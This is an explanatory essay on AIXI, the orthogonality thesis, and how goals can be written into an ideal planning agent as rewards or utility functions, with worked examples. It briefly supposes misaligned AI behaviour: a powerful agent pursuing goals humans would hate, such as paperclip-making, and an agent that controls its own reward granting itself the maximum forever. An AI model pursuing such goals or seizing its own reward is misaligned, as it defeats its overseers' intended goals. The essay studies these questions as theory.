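# Can an Ideal Planning Agent Be Given Any Goal? AIXI and the Independence of Intelligence and Goals

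## What does it mean to say that a planning agent can take any goal?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a planning agent predicts the results of each available course of action, scores them against a goal, and follows the course with the best score. The best-known ideal version is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and acts to maximize its expected reward. Nobody could build it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's definition ignores the computation that the agent itself would have to do.

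In an agent of this kind, predictions and goals are separate parts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that might carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If the parts are separate, an observer can't infer anything about an agent's goal from how well it predicts and plans. This is one of the main arguments for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

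### The parts of an agent

A navigation system that drives a car to a railway station is an agent. Its environment is whatever receives its actions and returns something to it, in this case the car, the roads, the weather and the other drivers. At each step the agent acts, for example by turning left or staying in lane, and then receives a percept. A percept contains an observation, such as the car's position or a sign warning of a queue. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, the percept also contains a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to increase.

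The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$, with $a$ for an action and $e$ for a percept. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have. "Take the motorway, and leave it at the third junction if a sign there warns of a queue" could be part of one policy, and "keep to the back road" part of another. A planning agent compares whole policies because the value of an action often depends on how the agent will use the information it gains by taking it.

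The agent compares policies using a utility function, a rule that scores whole histories or states of the world. Unlike a reward, which arrives from outside as part of a percept, a utility function belongs to the agent and can depend on anything in the history. An agent that adds up its rewards has one particular utility function, the sum.

The agent rarely knows what will happen, so it compares policies by their expected utility, the average score with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent's world model, the part that makes predictions, predicts that the motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 80 minutes on the fifth, when there is a queue. It predicts that the back road always takes 45. If the utility function subtracts one point for every minute of travel, the motorway policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−80) = −40. The back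 road policy has an expected utility of −45, so the agent takes the motorway.

Now suppose the passenger has a train to catch in 50 minutes, and the new utility function awards 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it. The motorway scores 0.8 and the back road scores 1, so the agent takes the back road. Only the utility function has changed, since the world model made the same predictions both times and the agent compared the policies in the same way.

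A design with this property is goal-agnostic: its world model and planning procedure stay the same whichever goal its builder puts in. (*What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a forum FAQ, uses the phrase differently, for systems, chiefly predictors such as language models, that have no unconditional preferences about the outside world.)

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.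 In principle, an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could have any of these goals.

The answer depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because he needs his readers to accept only that the man could plan brilliantly around his strange indifference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments,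 which also doesn't require the goals to be sensible.

Some philosophers prefer a more demanding notion of intelligence, on which a being devoted to making paperclips could not be truly intelligent. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if a system can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the output of a star), refusing to call it "intelligent" doesn't change what it can do. This seems right for the purpose of prediction. It also means that the thesis is more modest than it may sound, since it leaves open whether devoting oneself to making paperclips is reasonable.

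Bostrom's "more or less" allows for some exceptions, which he thinks do not undermine the main idea. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be unintelligent will probably not remain intelligent for long.

The thesis has a precursor in the work of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that belief alone cannot move anyone to act. On Hume's view, a person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. An obvious objection to orthogonality is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, for instance about what is morally good, and that these beliefs would produce matching motives whatever the agent had wanted before. If Hume's view were true of all minds, this objection would fail, because the beliefs could not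 produce those motives by themselves.

Philosophers still dispute Hume's view. *Belief and Motivation* (2013) defends the opposite position, that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. It argues that rationality requires a person to be motivated to do whatever she believes she has most reason to do, and that a person with a capacity for rational agency can become motivated by exercising that capacity.

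Bostrom therefore does not rest the thesis on Hume, and gives three ways it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring them. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs or desires, and still direct it at any chosen end. To reject the thesis on these grounds, a critic has to show that no agent could be very good at planning without acquiring moral beliefs that control its actions, not just that such beliefs can motivate people.

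Yudkowsky splits the thesis into a weak form and a strong form, and introduces both with a story. Aliens arrive and credibly offer a fortune for every paperclip that humans make. Humans would have no special intellectual difficulty with the job. They would estimate how many paperclips different policies would yield and look for one that yields many. They would also remember to eat, and they could see the use of doing some science first. The weak form of the thesis is that, because these questions are tractable, there is a possible agent design that makes paperclips unpaid, as its own final goal.

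The strong form adds that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. It need not be twisted, inefficient, or blind to how pointless paperclips are. In Yudkowsky's test, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake must be able to make them at least as well as a superintelligence that someone pays to make them. The strong form would be false if the agent had to be less intelligent to keep its goal.

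Both forms apply only to goals that an agent could make progress on. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, however much they were paid. Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding outward actions that achieve a goal as the goal's own difficulty, which keeps the strong form from being true by definition. If agents with some goals had particular trouble keeping those goals, or designing successors that shared them, that would be evidence against the thesis.

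### Four claims that go by one name

People who say that an intelligent agent "can have any goal" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky make, is that for any given goal, an agent with that goal could exist. This contradicts the belief that a clever enough machine would work out what is good and then do it. A single counterexample refutes that belief, even if it is a machine nobody would want to build.

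The claim that one design accepts every goal is different from the claim that every goal has some design that accepts it. Yudkowsky explicitly declines to make the first claim about designs in general, and he offers a variant of AIXI as an example of a design that takes some goals more readily than others. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum essay, describes what a design that accepts every goal would look like. It would have a world model, a planner and a reward function, and an engineer could swap any one of them without disturbing the other two. The essay also distinguishes choosing any goal when building a system from switching goals while the system is running. An agent could allow any goal to be chosen at the start but not allow it to be changed later.

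Bostrom holds that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, but he adds in a footnote that this does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. He expects the difficulty to vary from goal to goal, and thinks a paperclip-maker would be easier to create than a machine with human-like values. Armstrong, who defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise distinguishes the agents that could exist from those that people could build.

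In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gives a precise version of the ease claim. He divides the development of an intelligent system into two subprocesses, one that builds in intelligence and one that builds in goals. The claim is that developers could vary either a great deal without much affecting how well the other works. Commenters on the post treat this as a useful simplification that fails on close inspection. A system may pick up its goals from the same experiences that make it generally capable, so developers cannot always adjust one and leave the other alone.

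The fourth claim is that an AI system's intelligence gives little or no evidence about its goals, so a powerful system will probably have goals that humans would hate. This is a claim about likelihood, and logical possibility does not support it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that readers draw this conclusion anyway, partly because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". The essay reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is, and a commenter objected to one of the second poll's options while it was still open. Still, the change of wording should not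 have mattered so much if the respondents shared a clear idea of the thesis.

The argument over how likely AI systems are to have dangerous goals depends on how much anyone knows about how those systems will be built. One participant in the discussion under Ngo's post compares the situation to rolling a die loaded in some unknown way. A player who learns that every face but one means disaster should worry, even though the die is not fair. By analogy, if most possible goals would lead to catastrophe when pursued by a powerful agent, that is some reason to worry while people don't know how such agents will be built. The reply is that engineers build things on purpose, which narrows the possibilities to a small region, and that they have a long record of making things that do roughly what they want. Neither side can use an ideal agent to settle the disagreement, because an ideal agent has no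 developers and no training.

### The claim under test

AIXI and its relatives bear directly on the first two of these claims, that agents with any given goal could exist and that a single design could accept them all. The reason is visible in the rule by which such an agent chooses. Let $P(h \mid \pi)$ be the probability that the agent's world model gives to a complete history $h$ if the agent follows the policy $\pi$, and let $u(h)$ be the utility of that history. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the chosen policy is

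$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,u(h),$$

which is the policy with the highest expected utility. The goal enters only through $u$. Someone who replaced it with another function would not have to alter the probabilities or the instruction to find the maximum, just as the car's figures for the motorway stayed put when the passenger had a train to catch. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that AI safety may call for a utility function of this sort, a module that a user could specify.

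*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes the separation of beliefs and goals at the outset, and that evolved minds lack it, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. The objection is correct about decision theory. The formula was written with separate terms for beliefs and goals, so it cannot show that the two are separable. The point about organisms has less force against the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some agent with each goal could exist, whether or not evolution would produce it. The formula seems to supply such an agent for every $u$, because an ideal planning agent picks the policy with the highest expected score, and the scoring rule $u$ is a free parameter.

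## How does an agent that simulates possible futures choose its actions?

The formula for the best policy takes the probabilities $P(h \mid \pi)$ as given. On the drive to the station, the navigation system had a figure for how often the motorway jams, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has no such figures. AIXI produces them from scratch, using the same rule in every world.

Hutter built AIXI from two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which owes much to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, finds the best course of action when the agent knows how probable each result is. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction predicts how a sequence will continue without being given the probabilities, so long as some computable process generates the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence without affecting it. In 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic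 Complexity* extended the predictor to sequences that depend on an agent's actions, and used it to replace the known probabilities that decision theory had assumed.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) begins with an agent that knows its environment completely. With unlimited computing power, the agent can simulate every possible way of behaving and choose the best. Hutter points out that this makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to state exactly. Nobody has a list of rules for traffic like the short one for chess. An agent that doesn't fully know its environment therefore first needs to decide which worlds to simulate and how much weight to give each.

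### The candidate environments

AIXI simulates every world that fits what it has seen so far. A candidate world is a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each, before reading the next, so a percept can't depend on later actions. Otherwise the program can do anything a computer can do. It might contain a chess opponent, a weather system, or a rule that makes the agent's first action decide what happens a thousand steps later. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that a short summary of the present situation contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter drops this assumption and treats the complete history as the situation, so no situation occurs twice.

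The agent tests each program by feeding it the actions the agent has actually taken and comparing the output with the percepts the agent has received. It permanently discards any program that gets even one percept wrong. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes this elimination as how AIXI learns.

Each of these programs always gives the same output for the same actions, but together they can represent random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, are equivalent to not knowing which of 1,024 programs is running, each with its own fixed list of ten results. The main assumption is that the environment is computable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that computable environments include every physical process if, as most people accept,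 a computer can simulate any process that uses finite resources. They mention one dissenter, Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could reproduce.

Eliminating programs isn't enough for the agent to predict what it will see next. Suppose it has seen a hundred red lights in a row. One remaining program outputs red forever, another switches to blue at step 101, another at step 102, and so on. All of them fit the evidence, and however long the agent waits, there will still be infinitely many programs that fit, and they won't all predict the same next light.

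### The universal prior

AIXI therefore gives the programs different weights. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program has about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. These starting weights are called the universal prior.

The weights are powers of two because they are the probabilities of producing each program by tossing a coin for every bit. A particular 2-bit program has probability 1/4, and a particular 3-bit program has probability 1/8. Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a sequence as the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, would print something beginning with that sequence if its input came from coin tosses. A sequence with a short program therefore has a high probability. Program length depends on which universal machine the designer chooses as the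 reference machine, so a different choice gives somewhat different weights.

Hutter traces the scheme to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence, and William of Ockham, who is famous for preferring the simplest. AIXI does both. In the case of the hundred red lights, a program that switches colour at step 101 has to store that number, so it is longer and has less weight than a program that shows red forever. The agent therefore expects another red light but does not rule out a blue one.

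Solomonoff proved that prediction on this basis works. In the simplest case, some program prints the sequence with certainty, and the shortest such program is $K$ bits long. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that in fact came at step $t$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p_t)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K .$$

For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the right-hand side is about 347. Each time the predictor gives the true symbol a probability below one half, the sum grows by more than 1/4, so this can happen at most 1,386 times, even in an endless sequence. The predictor doesn't need to be given the program or its length.

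Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions similarly converge on the truth, given the actions the agent takes. He also points out that this does not prove that AIXI's behaviour converges on the best possible behaviour. An agent can predict the results of its usual actions very well and still be wrong about what would happen if it did something else.

### Looking ahead with two programs

To see how the agent gets from weights to an action, suppose there are only two candidate programs and the agent will act twice. At each step it presses a left or a right button, and a light then shows red or blue. Program A is 2 bits long and shows red for left and blue for right. Program B is 3 bits long and does the reverse. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent's utility function is the number of red lights it sees.

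To evaluate pressing left first, the agent runs both programs. Under A the light would be red, which would rule out B, and the agent would press left again for a second red. Under B the light would be blue, which would rule out A, and the agent would switch to the right button and see one red. The value of pressing left first is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

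If the agent pressed right first, it would see blue and then red under A, and red twice under B. Pressing right first is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, so the agent presses left.

The order of the calculation matters. The agent worked out the best second press for each colour it might see, then averaged over the colours, and then compared the two first presses. In a longer problem, it would work backwards from the last step in the same way, taking the maximum whenever it acts and the average whenever the environment responds. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

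The alternating calculation gives an average of 5/3 reds, which is correct because the agent will know the first colour when it chooses its second press. If it had to commit to both presses in advance, its best plan would be to press left twice, for two reds under A and none under B, an average of 4/3. If it worked out the best pair of presses for each program and averaged only at the end, it would expect two reds, but it could count on getting them only if it knew from the start which program was running.

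The difference between 5/3 and 4/3 is the value of being able to respond to what the first press reveals. AIXI explores for the same reason, without a separate instruction to do so and without valuing novelty for its own sake. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the resulting knowledge to bring more reward later, and it stops when it is sure enough about the environment.

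Now suppose the builder replaces the utility function with one that counts blue lights.

| First press | Light under A (probability 2/3) | Light under B (probability 1/3) | Value when counting reds | Value when counting blues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | red | blue | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Right | blue | red | 4/3 | 5/3 |

The values swap, so the agent presses right. Only the score at the end of each imagined future has changed. The programs' weights, the colours of the simulated lights, and the way the agent alternates between taking maximums and averages all stay the same. The two goals are equally easy here because the example is symmetrical, but in an asymmetrical environment reds could be far easier to get than blues.

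### The full equation

AIXI performs the same calculation with every program and over its whole lifetime. In the form that Hutter gives, with $k$ for the present step and $m$ for the last step of the agent's life, the next action is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

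It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight in the universal prior.
- $U$ is the reference machine. $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is what the machine prints when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- $o_i$ and $r_i$ are the observation and the reward at step $i$, which together make up the percept.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that print exactly this series of percepts. The percepts before step $k$ are the agent's real history, and those from step $k$ onwards belong to one imagined future. A program has to match both to be in the sum.
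- The square bracket adds up the rewards in that imagined future.
- Each $\sum_{o_i r_i}$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at step $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ takes the best action at that step. The first operation is $\arg\max$ because the agent needs the action itself as well as its value.

The weights in the equation don't add up to 1, but this doesn't affect the choice. In the example, the raw weights of 1/4 and 1/8 would have given 5/8 for left and 4/8 for right. Dividing both by 3/8, the sum of the weights, gives 5/3 and 4/3, so left is still higher.

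Unlike the earlier formula, which chose among policies, the equation doesn't include them, but Hutter proves that both lead to the same actions. The red-and-blue example has eight policies, since for each of the two first presses there are four ways of responding to the colour. The best policy for counting reds is to press left, then left again after red or right after blue. The alternating calculation finds this policy without listing the other seven.

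The letter $r$ appears in several places, but in most of them a reward is only something for the programs to predict, like the colour of a light. The goal enters only inside the square bracket, where reward counts as something worth having. The bracket corresponds to $u(h)$ in the formula for the best policy.

The bracket also contains $m$, which sets how far ahead the agent cares about reward. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, use a simple environment to show that choosing this horizon means choosing a preference. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 steps, 1 for the next 4,900, and at random after that. Over 100 steps, the random agent can expect a total reward of 50 and the other gets nothing. Over 5,000 steps, the random agent can expect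 2,500 and the other gets 4,900. Which agent is better depends on which period matters, and AIXI's builder decides that by choosing $m$, or a discounting scheme that gives later rewards less weight.

No computer can evaluate the equation exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed its next percept is slow or will run forever. The agent could therefore never finish working out which programs belong in the sum. As Wyeth and Hutter note, earlier work found procedures that approach AIXI's choices in the limit. Such a procedure keeps revising its choice until it settles on an action within any chosen margin of optimal, but it gives no signal when it has settled. To finish its computation, an agent has to consider fewer environments or search less thoroughly.

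Yudkowsky and Muhia, in *AIXI*, compare the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, which is unrealistic but which students need to understand before they can understand real balls. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, because it considers arguably the most general class of environments. The comparison with the sphere is useful as evidence about goals only if the features that AIXI leaves out, above all limits on computing power, do not link goals to planning in real agents.

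### Received reward and built-in utility

The red-and-blue agent's builder wrote the goal into it, whereas the original AIXI's bracket always contains the sum of the rewards it receives.

In their work on measuring intelligence, Legg and Hutter explain why they prefer this arrangement. If a builder puts a goal into an agent in advance, the agent is limited to that goal. The builder could explain a new goal in words, but then the agent would have to understand language, and even a dog or a cat can't follow such an explanation. People train dogs with treats instead. In a narrow sense the dog's goal never changes, because it always wants more treats, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever trick the trainer is rewarding that day. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's agents always maximise reward, but the environment determines what they have to do to get it.

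This was part of AIXI's purpose from the beginning. The 2000 paper says that designers usually know neither the environment a system will work in nor the utility function it should have, and it presents AIXI as a formal solution to both problems. In the later account, Hutter gives a blunter reason for having the reward pass only from the environment to the agent. He says that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

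The agent then has to learn what earns reward. Suppose that each program in the example comes in two versions, both one bit longer than the original. One version pays a reward of 1 for every red light, and the other pays 1 for every blue light. There are now four candidates:

- A, paying for red, with probability 1/3
- A, paying for blue, with probability 1/3
- B, paying for red, with probability 1/6
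- B, paying for blue, with probability 1/6

Pressing left first earns a reward if the program is A and rewards red, or is B and rewards blue. The probability of this is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Pressing right first also has a 1/2 probability of earning a reward. Either way, the light and the reward together identify the program, so the agent can be sure of a reward from its second press. Both first presses therefore give an expected total reward of 3/2, and the agent has no reason to prefer one.

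After that it acts like an agent with a definite goal. If pressing left brought a red light and a reward, it presses left again. If pressing left brought a red light and no reward, it presses right to get a blue light. The agent uses the same equation in both cases, so the difference in its behavior comes entirely from whoever or whatever gives the rewards. Because it starts without knowing which color is rewarded, it can expect a slightly lower reward, 3/2, than the 5/3 an agent with either goal built in could expect.

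In the original AIXI, guesses about the task are part of the world model. Genewein and colleagues describe the agent as treating every computable reward function as a hypothesis and giving simpler ones more weight before it has any evidence. It would therefore start out more confident that red gives reward than that red gives reward on every seventh step. A commenter on the forum essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* points out a risk. The mechanism that generates rewards is part of AIXI's environment, and if the prior gives too much weight to a bad hypothesis about that mechanism, the agent could remain badly wrong about what produces reward. It would still be maximising expected reward, but an observer might think it had acquired the wrong goal.

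Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot. The robot's reward would combine a measure of its condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. Changing the proportions of these two parts, or replacing the teacher, would make the robot work towards something else without any change to AIXI.

This makes the original AIXI weaker evidence for the orthogonality thesis than it first appears. The thesis is about final goals, and every copy of AIXI with the same lifetime has the same final goal, which is to receive as much reward as possible. Winning at chess and collecting red lights are means to that end. AIXI shows that one planner can take on a huge variety of tasks, but not that it can have a variety of final goals.

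Legg and Hutter acknowledge that putting reward in the environment is a little artificial. They point out that a universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and humans have this interpretation built in, as with the pain of touching something hot. If reward were instead part of the agent, an agent with complete control over it could give itself the maximum forever, and the framework would become meaningless. They conclude that the most accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment.

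Other versions of AIXI write the goal into the agent's scoring rule. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, describes one by a contributor called Anja, who replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter give a general and rigorous definition, which covers infinite lifetimes and requires the utility function to be continuous, a condition which ensures that a best policy exists. For a finite lifetime, the change to the equation is small:

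$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The utility function $u$ replaces the bracketed term. The percepts $e_i$ no longer need to include a reward, so the programs only have to predict observations. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the original AIXI represents only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and that the new version represents a much wider class.

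In this version, different copies of the agent can have different final goals. The builder of a red-counting agent replaces $u$ with the number of red lights. The agent presses left at the first step because its goal is already specified, though it still has to learn which button produces red. If someone later began rewarding it for blue lights, it would treat the rewards as another observation and continue counting red lights.

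## Which goals can be written into such an agent?

Replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function seems to let a builder give it many new goals. How many depends on which goals a sum of rewards could already express. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything people mean by a goal or a purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field.

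### What a sum of rewards can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences. An agent with a goal prefers some histories to others, and it also prefers some gambles over histories to others, since it can rarely be sure which history its actions will produce. Four conditions on these preferences come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

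- *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *A break-even point.* If it ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, then some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

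Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

Bowling and colleagues point out that a utility function of this kind can always be turned into rewards. Whoever gives the rewards pays the agent, after each step, the change in utility that the step produced:

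$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h\cdot t$ is the same history with the new step $t$ added. If the utility of the record goes from 0 to 3 and then down to 2, the rewards are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. The converse also holds, since a sum of rewards is itself a utility function.

Over a finite lifetime, then, the two versions of AIXI can rank histories in all the same ways. The reward version needs someone outside the agent to keep the complete record and work out each reward, while the utility version needs its builder to know the whole rule for ranking histories in advance. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch, the forum contributor whose version of AIXI scores whole sequences, calls the builder's task a strictly harder problem.

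Most work on reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of the environment and the current action. Bowling and colleagues proved that Markov rewards can represent a goal if and only if the agent's preferences meet a fifth condition, about time. Without discounting, the condition is that if two futures are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them has an extra step put in front of it.

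Some simple tasks fail this condition. In an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, there are two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Imagine an agent that passes through room 1 and then room 2, and presses a left or a right button in each. Left then right is acceptable, and so is right then left. Pressing the same button twice is not. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for the two buttons in room 1, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards in room 2. The two acceptable policies must tie for the best total, which can be called $v$:

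$$x_L + y_R = v, \qquad x_R + y_L = v .$$

Adding these gives $(x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R) = 2v$. The bracketed sums are the totals for the two unacceptable policies. Neither can exceed $v$, the best total any policy can achieve, so both equal $v$. Therefore, any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

A utility function over histories can express this by assigning 1 to the histories left–right and right–left and 0 to the other two. This works because it scores both presses together, whereas a Markov reward must score each press separately. The same reasoning covers a task such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which Abel and colleagues also show Markov rewards cannot express.

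These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. That is a good reason to score histories for an agent like AIXI, which considers every computable environment at once.

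### Preferences that no scoring of histories captures

Scoring histories removes the fifth condition but keeps the first four, and some recognisable goals break those.

Suppose a taxi company wants its cars to earn as much as possible, provided that the expected number of accidents is no more than two a year. Plan A earns 10 with two accidents. Plan B earns 15 with four, so the company rejects it. Now suppose that a coin toss will decide whether the cars run at all. Plan A then has an expected income of 5 and one expected accident. Plan B has 7.5 and two, which is within the limit, so the company prefers B. The coin toss affects both plans equally but reverses the company's preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that goals with constraints on averages fall outside the reward hypothesis. Such goals also fall outside expected utility,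 since no way of scoring individual histories produces the reversal. A builder could, however, express a limit on the accidents within each history by giving a low score to every history that exceeds it.

Absolute priorities violate the condition about break-even points. If the company puts avoiding accidents above everything else, and considers speed only when choosing between equally safe plans, then it will not accept even a tiny added probability of an accident for a faster journey. One response is to give rewards several components instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can capture any set of deterministic policies, including the set in the two-room example. Heinisch suggests scoring histories with a number system that contains infinite and infinitesimal values, so that a single event could outweigh any finite amount of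 something else. Both approaches give up part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to allow more goals.

In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the task requires a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so any rule that scores histories gives them the same score. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a preference about impossible outcomes and deliberately exclude it. For example, someone may reasonably want a guard to be brave even if no danger ever comes, but that preference is about the guard's character rather than about what happens.

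These exclusions affect any agent that maximises expected utility, however intelligent it is. They weaken the claim that one design accepts every goal, but have less effect on the claim that an agent with any given goal could exist, because a different design might handle averages or absolute priorities directly.

### The first utility functions for AIXI

Several people had put other goals into AIXI-like agents before anyone defined the general case. In 2011, Laurent Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which have no external reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives their utility functions. Two of these agents, Square and Shannon, assign a history $h$ higher utility the lower its probability $\xi(h)$ under the agent's own world model. The Square agent's utility is $-\xi(h)$, and the Shannon agent's is $-\log \xi(h)$. With logarithms to base 2, a history with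 a probability of 1/1,024 has a Shannon utility of 10.

When every program is deterministic, a surprising percept rules out hypotheses, so an agent that seeks surprises learns about its environment. But if the environment contains a fair coin, each toss halves the probability of the history and adds 1 to the Shannon score, so an agent with this goal could watch coin tosses forever without learning anything. *AIXIjs* (2017) reports that the Square and Shannon agents both fail in general when the environment is random. Orseau's later agent scores the information a percept provides about which hypothesis is true, so it gains nothing more from the coin once it knows the coin is fair.

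The goal can depend on the world model, as it does in these agents. Two builders who write the same formula but start from different priors get different utility functions, because $\xi$ appears in the formula. The design is still goal-agnostic, because changing the goal doesn't change $\xi$.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines an agent with an arbitrary utility function that gives every finite history a score between 0 and 1, and treats AIXI as a special case. Heinisch published a version in 2012, and Alex Mennen soon replied to it with *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*. Mennen's function scores a program together with the agent's actions, so it can depend on events in the simulated world that the agent never observes. Mennen also noted that problems arise when the agent's lifetime is infinite.

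### Goals with no best policy

If an agent has a finite lifetime, every utility function over histories has a best policy. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, so there are finitely many policies, and at least one must have the highest expected utility. An agent that lives forever has infinitely many policies, so for every policy there may be another with higher expected utility.

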